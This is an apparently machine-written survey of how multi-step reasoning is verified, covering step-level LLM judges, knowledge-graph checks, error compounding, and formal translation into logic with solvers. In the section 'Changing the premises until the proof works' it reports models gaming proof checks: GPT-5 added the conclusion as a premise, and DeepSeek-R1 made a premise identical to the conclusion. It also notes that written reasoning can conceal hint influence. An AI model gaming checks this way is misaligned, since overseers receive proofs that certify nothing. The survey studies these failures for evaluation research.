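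Three strong models, including GPT-5.2, agreed with the annotators' final labels on only 67 to 72 per cent of steps, even though the annotators saw the models' labels while they worked. Some of the disagreement is about whether a step was useful rather than whether it was true, because a harmless search that finds nothing counts as neutral. The models again leaned towards calling steps correct.

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides the correct answer to every hop of 967 four-hop questions. One question asks which political party in the country of *Candida*'s author was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of ways to choose three people from seven. The answers to the four hops are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael. A researcher can compare a model's steps with these answers to see exactly where its reasoning goes wrong.

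The fourth hop was the hardest. With written reasoning, GPT-5.4 got 79.6 per cent of fourth hops right and at least 92.7 per cent of each of the others. Without written reasoning, models relying on their own earlier answers got the fourth hop wrong 33.0 per cent of the time on average. Giving them the correct earlier answers lowered this error rate by only 4.7 points, so most of the errors came from the hop itself. Models that answered all four hops correctly when asked separately still got only about 60 per cent of the full questions right without written reasoning. Gu and colleagues tested models on answering questions rather than on judging other models' answers, but a judge that checks each hop separately could also miss a failure to combine them.

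A database can take over part of the judging. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, use a knowledge graph, which stores facts as two entities joined by a relation. To find Justin Bieber's brother, a path can go from Justin to his father, Jeremy Bieber, and from Jeremy to his son Jaxon. The program checks a written chain like this:

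1. It matches each step to the closest fact in the graph. The match score is the average of the cosine similarity between step and fact and two scores for how well the step names the fact's entities.
2. If any step's match score is below 0.7, the chain has a factual error.
3. If a step does not start from the entity where the previous step ended, the chain is incoherent.
4. If the chain passes both tests, the program checks its final answer.

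Cosine similarity helps find the fact here but does not determine whether the steps connect. If a step has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a fact but includes only one of the fact's two entities, the match score is about 0.63 and the step fails.

The third test would probably catch the sponge chain, because the chain's first fact goes from krill to tiny animals, but the second starts again from sponges. On 100 of ChatGPT's answers, the program's verdicts closely matched those of two human experts, with F1 scores of about 0.89 for faithful chains and 0.91 for unfaithful ones.

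Steps can connect without forming a valid argument, though. For example, a path from Justin to his father to his father's daughter connects, but it does not show that Justin has a brother. The program would detect this error only because it has the right answer. The rule can also reject good reasoning, since two premises may together support a conclusion without either starting where the other ends. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the graph is complete and that each step states one fact, which suits simple questions about people and places better than most documents.

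### Errors over a long chain

A small chance of error at each step adds up for a judge, just as it does for the reasoning itself. If a judge has a 95 per cent chance of being right about each step, independently, it has a 60 per cent chance of being right about all ten steps of a chain and a 36 per cent chance of being right about all twenty steps of a longer one. To have a 95 per cent chance of being right about all ten, it would need to be 99.5 per cent accurate on each. Current models can produce much longer chains. The 1,920 solutions in *Reasoning Jury* (2026) average about 154 steps. At 95 per cent per step, a judge would get every step right in about one in 2,700 solutions of that length.

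Errors are rarely independent. Suppose nine chains in ten are easy and the judge is right about 99 per cent of their steps, while the rest are hard and it is right about only 59 per cent. The average is still 95 per cent, but the judge is right about all ten steps in 81 per cent of chains, because its mistakes are concentrated in the hard ones. That figure would be 95 per cent if the judge always got every step in a chain right or every step wrong, and 50 per cent if it never made two mistakes in the same chain. A user who knows only the average accuracy per step can therefore conclude only that the judge gets every step right in somewhere between 50 and 95 per cent of chains.

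What a user needs to know is how often an approved chain is valid, and that depends on which mistakes the judge makes. Suppose it accepts a share a of correct steps and rejects a share r of wrong ones, again independently. A valid chain of n steps passes with probability aⁿ, and a chain with one wrong step passes with probability aⁿ⁻¹(1 − r). Dividing the second by the first gives

(1 − r)/a

which does not depend on the length. With both rates at 95 per cent, 60 per cent of valid ten-step chains pass but only 3 per cent of those with one wrong step. If the two kinds are equally common, 95 per cent of the approved chains are valid. For this judge, length mainly leads to the rejection of good chains. With Gemini 2.0 Thinking's rates on *PRMBench*, 31 per cent of the valid chains and 18 per cent of the flawed ones would pass, so only 64 per cent of approved chains would be valid.

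Finding the faulty step also gets harder as chains grow, partly because there are more steps to choose from. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) asked six strong models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find where an AI agent's work went wrong. The best result was 63.2 per cent on short scientific tasks and 26.8 per cent on long software tasks. Within each field, the models also made the largest location errors on the longest runs. In *DeFA* (2026), the best method was right on only 17.2 per cent of runs with 33 to 130 steps.

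*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) gives one reason a judge can correctly reject a chain but blame the wrong document. A wrong step may look plausible until its consequences appear, so the first step the judge rejects can come after the one that introduced the error.

### Belief, style and family resemblance

People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. A language model could make the same mistake with the sponge chain, just as an entailment model could. The judges in *PRMBench*, *Hard2Verify* and *AdvancedMathBench* were too lenient. In one *Hard2Verify* solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and the judge approved the step without mentioning the gap.

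None of these tests varies how believable the conclusion is while keeping the faulty reasoning the same, so they do not show how much of the leniency is belief bias. *ProcessBench* could give a first indication, because it contains 521 solutions with a wrong step but a correct final answer. If judges missed more errors in these than in equally difficult solutions with wrong answers, that would suggest the answer was influencing them.

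The evidence that presentation affects models' judgments is clearer. In *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5 rejected valid proofs 95 times, and in 94 of these cases it was too strict. It often treated customary omissions, equivalent wordings or harmless choices of notation as errors. A confident tone seems to matter less. In *PRMBench*, GPT-4o scored 71.1 on false steps stated with great confidence and 72.0 on ordinary factual errors.

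The wording of the request can affect a model's judgment as much as the wording of the solution. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step instead of only the first error, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for finding the first error rose from 52.5 to 62.8, while the score for ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

A judge may also favour solutions by its own model or a closely related one. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9 per cent of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85.1 per cent of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. Favouritism could explain this, but Gemini's errors may simply be harder to spot, since GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions. Pandit and colleagues tested how models judge their own solutions, and testing for favouritism within a family would require several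 related models. There is still good reason to choose an unrelated judge, because models with similar training may have learned the same falsehoods. *Reasoning Jury* uses four judges, none of which wrote the solutions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a test is circular if judges from one family are used both to train a model and to evaluate it.

### Second opinions, reasons and calibration

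Pandit and colleagues found that longer reasoning raised gpt-oss-20b's score for judging individual steps from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 of the model's quick judgements barely helped.

Kong and colleagues used a stricter rule, accepting a proof only if all eight passes approved it. This rule can catch errors that a majority vote misses. If a judge detects a certain error 30 per cent of the time, a majority will usually miss it, but at least one of eight independent passes will detect it 94 per cent of the time. In practice, the rule raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0 to 85.0 per cent and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4 to 79.4 per cent.

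Both changes are much smaller than independent passes would produce. Eight independent passes would have caught almost every invalid proof and rejected about four fifths of the valid ones, so the passes must mostly have repeated the same verdict, right or wrong. Repetition therefore helps only with errors that a judge sometimes detects.

Asking a judge to name the faulty step and explain the fault helps more directly, because it gives a person something to check, unlike a bare score. It also shows when the judge has reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3 per cent of the invalid proofs but gave the right reason for only 55.1 per cent. When Kong and colleagues trained a judge with rewards for good reasons as well as right verdicts, it rejected 72.1 per cent of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3 per cent when they rewarded only verdicts.

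Labelled errors can also show how far to trust a score. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a model to give each step both a score μ and a measure of reliability κ, and then lowers uncertain scores:

adjusted score = μ − 0.5 × √[μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)]

A step with μ = 0.9 gets 0.85 if κ is 8, but 0.75 if κ is 0. Labelled examples then determine the threshold for accepting a step. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) changes the training instead. Its judge accepted clearly fewer wrong steps but rejected slightly more correct ones.

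The largest gain came from expert labels. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert-marked proofs and 1,200 repaired ones. With the eight-pass rule, its score rose from 61.5 to 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5 on the same proofs. The test had only 94 proofs. None were in the training data, but other proofs of the same problems may have been, so the judge could do less well on new problems. Measuring a judge's error rate also requires labels like these.

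### The written chain and the computation behind it

A judge reads the text that a model wrote, which may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. If a prompt hints at an answer, for example, a model may adopt it and then write a derivation that never mentions the hint. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which written reasoning did not disclose such influences. Nguyen and colleagues' results also suggest that a model's answers do not always depend on the reasoning it writes. On one set of questions, ChatGPT scored 49.9 for its answers but 37.1 for its reasoning, and the researchers suspect that larger models can often give the correct answer without working it out.

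A reader can check whether an argument is valid without knowing how the model reached its conclusion. If every written step follows from its premises, so does the conclusion. But even a valid argument may have played no part in the model's decision, so the chain may not help a reader predict what the model will do next.

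## Can reasoning be translated into logic and checked by a program?

A language model that judges an argument may be influenced by the argument's wording or by having seen the conclusion in training. A solver, a program that checks formal logic, uses only the formulas it receives. Researchers therefore have language models rewrite arguments in first-order logic and then use a solver to check them. First-order logic is a formal language with symbols for individuals, their properties and relations, and the words "all" and "some". Rewriting arguments this way is called formal translation or autoformalization.

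### From sentences to a verdict

The earlier argument about Ana needs three formulas.

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Ana is a lawyer | Lawyer(ana) |
| All the lawyers voted for the plan | ∀x (Lawyer(x) → Voted(x)) |
| So Ana voted for the plan | Voted(ana) |

The symbol ∀x means "for every x", and the arrow means "if … then". To test the argument, a program gives the solver the two premises and the negation of the conclusion, ¬Voted(ana), and the solver checks whether all three can be true together. Putting Ana in place of x turns the second premise into "if Ana is a lawyer, then Ana voted for the plan". Since she is a lawyer, she voted for it, which contradicts the negation. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means the conclusion cannot be false when the premises are true, so the premises entail the conclusion.

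If only some of the lawyers voted for the plan, the second premise becomes

∃x (Lawyer(x) ∧ Voted(x))

which means that at least one x is a lawyer and voted for it. Now all three statements can be true, for example if Ana voted against the plan and another lawyer, Ben, voted for it. The solver returns "satisfiable" and can supply this counterexample.

The connecting symbol had to change along with the quantifier. A careless translator might write ∃x (Lawyer(x) → Voted(x)), which is true whenever someone is not a lawyer, even if no lawyer voted for the plan.

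When a conclusion does not follow from the premises, a program can run a second test with the conclusion in place of its negation. If the premises and the conclusion cannot all be true together, the premises contradict the conclusion. Otherwise, the premises neither prove nor contradict it. On hard problems, the solver may run out of time or return "unknown".

### What the verdict guarantees

If the solver works correctly, "unsatisfiable" proves that the formulas for the premises entail the formula for the conclusion. It does not prove that the formulas match the meaning of the documents or that the documents are true. If a document states that the lawyers voted on the plan and the translator writes that they voted for it, the solver will prove a conclusion that the document does not support. And if Ana is really an accountant, the argument is valid but unsound.

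Contradictory premises also let a solver "prove" any conclusion. If one document states that Ana is a lawyer and another that she is not, no situation makes both true, so any conclusion follows from them. A program should therefore check first that the premises can all be true together.

The solver's lack of background knowledge helps with the sponge chain. A faithful translation of the chain's two facts would not connect them to what sponges eat, so the conclusion would fail the test even though it is true. The conclusion could still pass if the program added a missing premise, as some systems do.

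### Early systems

In *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) used a language model to translate logic problems into formulas, a solver to work out the answers, and a final component to put the answers back into words. They chose the solver to suit the problem, such as Prover9 for first-order logic and Z3 for puzzles about who can repair which radios. If the formulas failed to run, the language model received the error message and tried again.

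Pan and colleagues' method improved performance across five sets of problems by an average of 39.2 per cent over asking the model directly, and 18.4 per cent over having it reason step by step. It guarantees faithful reasoning only when the translation into logic is correct. Error messages cannot ensure a correct translation, because a formula with its implication reversed still runs without an error.

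*LINC* (2023) also pairs a language model with a first-order prover and reports significant gains in nearly every setting. Its mistakes differed greatly in type and frequency from those of models reasoning step by step, so each method may help check the other.

### Checking a chain step by step

Both of those systems produce their own answers. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, check reasoning that a language model has already written:

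1. A language model translates the next step into a formula, adding new terms if the existing ones are not enough. If it fails repeatedly, the step is "untranslatable".
2. The solver checks whether the formulas accepted so far contradict the step. If they do, the step is a "contradiction".
3. If the accepted formulas entail the step, the program accepts it.
4. Otherwise, a language model looks for supporting premises in the question, the documents or common sense, and the program translates them. The solver discards any that conflict with what came before, then tests the step again. If it still does not follow, it is "ungrounded".

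A chain passes only if every step does. In the paper's example, a document contains the rule that children qualify for benefits if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The chain starts with the facts that Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. The next steps are that he is at most 18 in 2023, that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies, and that Charlie therefore qualifies. The age step needs the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The rule about children of 18 or younger is not in the document, but it follows from the rule about children under 21.

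If the chain had stated "at most 15", the solver would classify the claim as consistent with the age premise but unsupported by it, because someone who is at most 18 may also be at most 15. Feng and colleagues mistakenly write that the premise would contradict the claim. A person can easily confuse contradiction with lack of support, but a solver distinguishes them well.

The table shows results for chains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in per cent. The last column is calculated from the others.

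| Collection | Chains that passed | Right answers, chains that passed | Right answers, all chains | Right answers, chains that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45.2 | 94.1 | 75.8 | 61 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3 | 84.3 | 81.4 | 80 |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2 | 87.0 | 80.0 | 79 |

The first column counts only chains that passed every test, so the share that the program could translate is higher than the column shows. Most failures came from ungrounded steps rather than translation problems.

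On the logic puzzles, passing was a good sign that the answer was right. On the biomedical and legal questions, the difference in accuracy between chains that passed and chains that failed was small enough to be chance, since only about 86 biomedical and 56 legal chains passed. Failing on those questions is therefore almost no evidence that the answer is wrong. The figures also measure only whether the final answers were right, so they do not show how many of the chains that passed were logically coherent.

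Most of the successes depended on step 4, the search for premises. When Feng and colleagues switched it off, only 3.3, 2.9 and 0.6 per cent of chains passed. A language-model judge rated 87 to 96 per cent of the premises attributed to the source text as supported by it, and 84 to 93 per cent of the common-sense premises as acceptable. Some chains therefore probably passed because of a premise that a reader would reject, but VeriCoT lists the premises, so a reader can check them.

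*Prove What You Can* (2026) also tests each step against the premises cited for it, but draws a weaker conclusion from a failed check. If the translation or the proof fails, it leaves the step out of the validated set but does not count it as an error. It then uses the share of validated steps as a sign of how reliable the answer is. This avoids marking good reasoning as wrong because it is hard to translate, but it does not certify a chain that is only partly validated.

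### A commercial checker

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's rules. AWS describes the process in *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* The customer uploads a document, such as a leave policy, and the service extracts logical rules and a list of variables. A report links each rule to the passage it came from, and the customer reviews the rules and tests them on sample questions. Once the rules are in use, several language models translate each question and answer into those variables, and the service checks the result against the rules.

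The service marks text as ambiguous instead of giving a verdict when its confidence in the translation is below a threshold, according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*. This is sensible, but a wrong translation can still receive a high confidence score.

AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningValidFinding* defines a valid finding as one whose claims are "definitively true and logically implied by the premises", but the general guide warns that the verdict covers only what the policy's variables capture. A student who writes "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might get a valid verdict if no variable records whether the note is fake. That verdict would apply only to a translation that omits the word "fake", not to what the student wrote.

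Reviewing the rules once and reusing them is an advantage over translating every document afresh. But AWS recommends clear, well-structured source documents and warns that nested conditions and contradictory statements may not translate cleanly.

### Why mathematics is easier

Formal checking already works on a large scale in mathematics, where people and AI systems write proofs in languages such as Lean. A small program at Lean's core, called the kernel, checks every step, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote the proof. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI systems need symbolic checkers to certify their answers, cites a system by Xin and colleagues that in 2025 reached 95.08 per cent on miniF2F, a collection of olympiad-level problems. The kernel certified every accepted step. The paper adds that even strong learned judges accept too many errors to meet its standard of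 less than 1 per cent.

Problems in miniF2F come with formal statements, so the system did not have to translate them. When a new theorem does need translating, a mathematician can read the formal statement and check whether it matches the intended theorem. The kernel checks the whole proof, even if it runs to thousands of lines, from agreed definitions and axioms. In a chain of documents, however, every premise is a new assumption, and a mistake in translating any of them can produce a false proof.

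Mathematical terms also have definitions that the whole field shares, and large libraries already contain formal versions of them. News reports and policies use words such as "supports", "reasonable" and "linked to", whose meaning depends on context. The translator usually has to invent its own vocabulary and decide whether two phrases mean the same thing. It also has to handle possibilities and opinions. VeriCoT could not translate a step in a tax case saying "there might be jurisdictional implications".

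*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) uses traffic and wildlife laws from Texas. Expressing these laws in logic took close to 200 predicates (symbols for properties and relations), too many for people to check every rule by hand. Laws also refer to definitions and exceptions in other sections, which a program that translates one rule at a time will miss.

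### Ambiguous words and unstated premises

"A nurse checks every pump" can mean that one nurse checks them all, or that each pump has some nurse who checks it:

∃n ∀p Checks(n, p)

∀p ∃n Checks(n, p)

(Here n ranges over nurses and p over pumps.) The first formula entails the second, but the second does not entail the first. If a hospital needs one person to be responsible for all the pumps, a translator that chooses the first reading can make an inadequate rule pass. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a program that looks for translations of the same requirement that are not logically equivalent, and treats them as evidence that the wording is ambiguous.

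Unstated premises are harder to handle, because the program needs a rule for which ones a reader may assume. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, relabelled 400 examples from ContractNLI, a collection based on real confidentiality agreements. Under strict logic, 71 labels changed from entailment to neutral, meaning that the contract neither entails nor contradicts the claim. Only 14 changed the other way. One contract lets the recipient use information solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed. A lawyer might infer that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, but this does not strictly follow, because the purpose of the disclosure may not be stated there. The two annotators agreed on 81 per cent of labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether the text gave enough support.

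Wang and colleagues then compared asking a language model for the label directly with having it translate the texts for Z3. In the table, "wrongly accepted" is the share of all examples that were neutral but received the label "entailment". All figures are percentages.

| Model | Wrongly accepted, asked directly | Wrongly accepted, solver | Accuracy, asked directly | Accuracy, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
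| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3 | 3.9 | 63.1 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1 | 1.1 | 68.4 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4 | 8.2 | 66.0 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9 | 12.6 | 65.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4 | 11.3 | 55.9 | 42.1 |

The solver reduced false acceptances, which matter most when certifying a chain, with all five models. However, it lowered overall accuracy with four of them, in two cases to below the 48 per cent achieved by always choosing the most common label. Many of the errors were entailments that the solver could not prove because the translation left out an assumption. The listed mislabellings do not account for all the solver's errors, so part of the fall in false acceptances may come from faulty code that gave no usable verdict.

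When the models worked out the label from the formulas without running the Z3 solver, their accuracy was 58.6 to 83.0 per cent, higher in every case than with the solver. But they sometimes gave labels that did not follow from the formulas, so a model's statement that it has checked a formula cannot replace running the solver.

### Changing the premises until the proof works

A model that both translates a problem into logic and proves it can cheat by changing the premises to make the proof work. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested for this in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* by having GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into Lean and try to prove them. They found no systematic cheating when the models did both jobs in a single pass. The models usually reported failure rather than force a proof, even when the instructions hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

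Separating the translation into logic from the proof made things worse. The models first wrote the premises and the conclusion in Lean, then had to prove the conclusion without changing either. Over three runs of each problem, GPT-5 added premises in 107 cases. Kim and colleagues analysed 105 of them, and in 59 the new premise was the conclusion itself, so the proof was valid but didn't show that the conclusion followed from the original premises. GPT-5 tended to add premises after failed attempts at a proof, and a program could detect the additions by comparing the premises before and after.

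DeepSeek-R1's errors came earlier and were harder to find. In one problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule connecting the city with the event. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a claim about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its written reasoning included a remark that this would make the theorem trivial. The answer matched the expected one, the premises stayed the same between the two stages, and Kim and colleagues' language-model judge did not detect the error.

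A checker should therefore keep the translated premises fixed while it looks for a proof, and compare them with the documents in a separate step. It is also worth testing whether the premises can all be true together, because 12 of GPT-5's additions created a contradiction.

### Translating back and translating again

Amrollahi and colleagues propose a way to check a translation without having a correct one to compare it with. A language model translates a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and a solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. With Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the two formulas were equivalent for 44.7 to 67.1 per cent of rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When the formulas differed, a model tried to identify and repair the faulty stage, which raised the range to 78.9–85.7 per cent.

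When the two formulas disagree, the first may still be right, because the mistake may have come later. One author examined 25 formulas without seeing the solver's verdict and judged 13 of the 14 that passed and 8 of the 11 that failed to be faithful. The other four each had one detail wrong. The two formulas can also agree when the first is wrong. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version will lack it too, and the second translation will reproduce the error. An entailment model found signs of changed meaning in about 16 per cent of the rules that passed and 29 per cent of those that failed.

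In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested this method and several others on translations that ran without error and gave the expected verdict. They counted a translation as wrong if it was not logically equivalent to a reference version. For example, "x > 5" and "x < 5" are not equivalent, but a solver that checks only whether each can be true returns "satisfiable" for both. Of 950 translations by language models, 260 were wrong. The set left out translations that failed to run, so this is not an overall error rate.

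| Method | AUC for detecting wrong translations |
|---|---|
| Solver's verdict alone | 0.500 |
| Back-translation | 0.578 |
| Agreement among five translations | 0.863 |
| Language model trained to spot errors | 0.961 |

The first result follows from the design, since every translation had the expected verdict. The back-translation figure comes from a smaller set of 488, on which a version of the trained model reached 0.950. Independent retranslation did much better than back-translation, probably because each attempt started from the original text. But five attempts by the same model can still contain the same misinterpretation.

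The trained model was less reliable on unfamiliar material, with an AUC of 0.830 on one collection of logic problems and 0.642 on another. It also learned to predict whether a translation is equivalent to a reference, which does not always match what a reader would understand. On a set of disputed translations, it predicted the majority vote of a panel of language models with an AUC of 0.679, compared with 0.778 for an ordinary language-model judge.

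### Scoring a text by its logical form

*FOLBench* (Siddiqi, 2026) compares a text with a reference answer by translating both into first-order logic. Word overlap and embeddings can miss the difference between "Alice is Bob's parent" and "Bob is Alice's parent". *FOLBench* turns each formula into a graph and computes six scores. Four compare the arguments of each predicate, the scope of quantifiers, the quantifier that governs each variable, and the formulas' standardised forms. The other two measure the number of edits needed to turn one graph into the other and the best overall match between their parts.

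As printed, some of the formulas cannot detect the errors they are meant to catch. The predicate score divides the number of arguments that two predicates share by the number in the reference. Parent(Alice, Bob) and Parent(Bob, Alice) share both names, so they score 2/2 = 1. The quantifier score compares the scope of each quantifier but not the quantifier itself, so "everyone voted" and "someone voted" also score 1. The software may work differently from the formulas, and the comparison of standardised forms should still distinguish the last pair.

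The translator is a small language model, which Siddiqi rates by logical equivalence. *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models* (2023) defines this as the share of rows on which two formulas' truth tables agree. The small model scored 0.788, compared with 0.849 for an older and larger translator and 0.855 for GPT-4. Because a wrong translation can still score above zero, these figures are not the share of translations that are correct. Suppose a rule taxes adults who live in a town and have no other home, and the translator writes that they do have another home. The two truth tables have 16 rows and differ in only two, so this serious error scores 0.875. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) describes stricter measures such as exact match, which can reject a correct formula written in another way.

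Siddiqi applied the six scores to two collections of sentence pairs, one labelled for logical equivalence and the other for entailment. He first removed 33 of 2,836 pairs from one and 488 of 15,000 from the other because the translator had invented content. The program grouped pairs with similar scores, but it did this separately for each label, so the groups do not show whether the scores distinguish one label from another. The abstract reports a strong correlation with expert judgements, but the paper gives no figures for it.

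Even with perfect translations, *FOLBench* would measure how closely a text matches a reference, not whether a conclusion follows from its premises. A solver given the same translations could test that directly.
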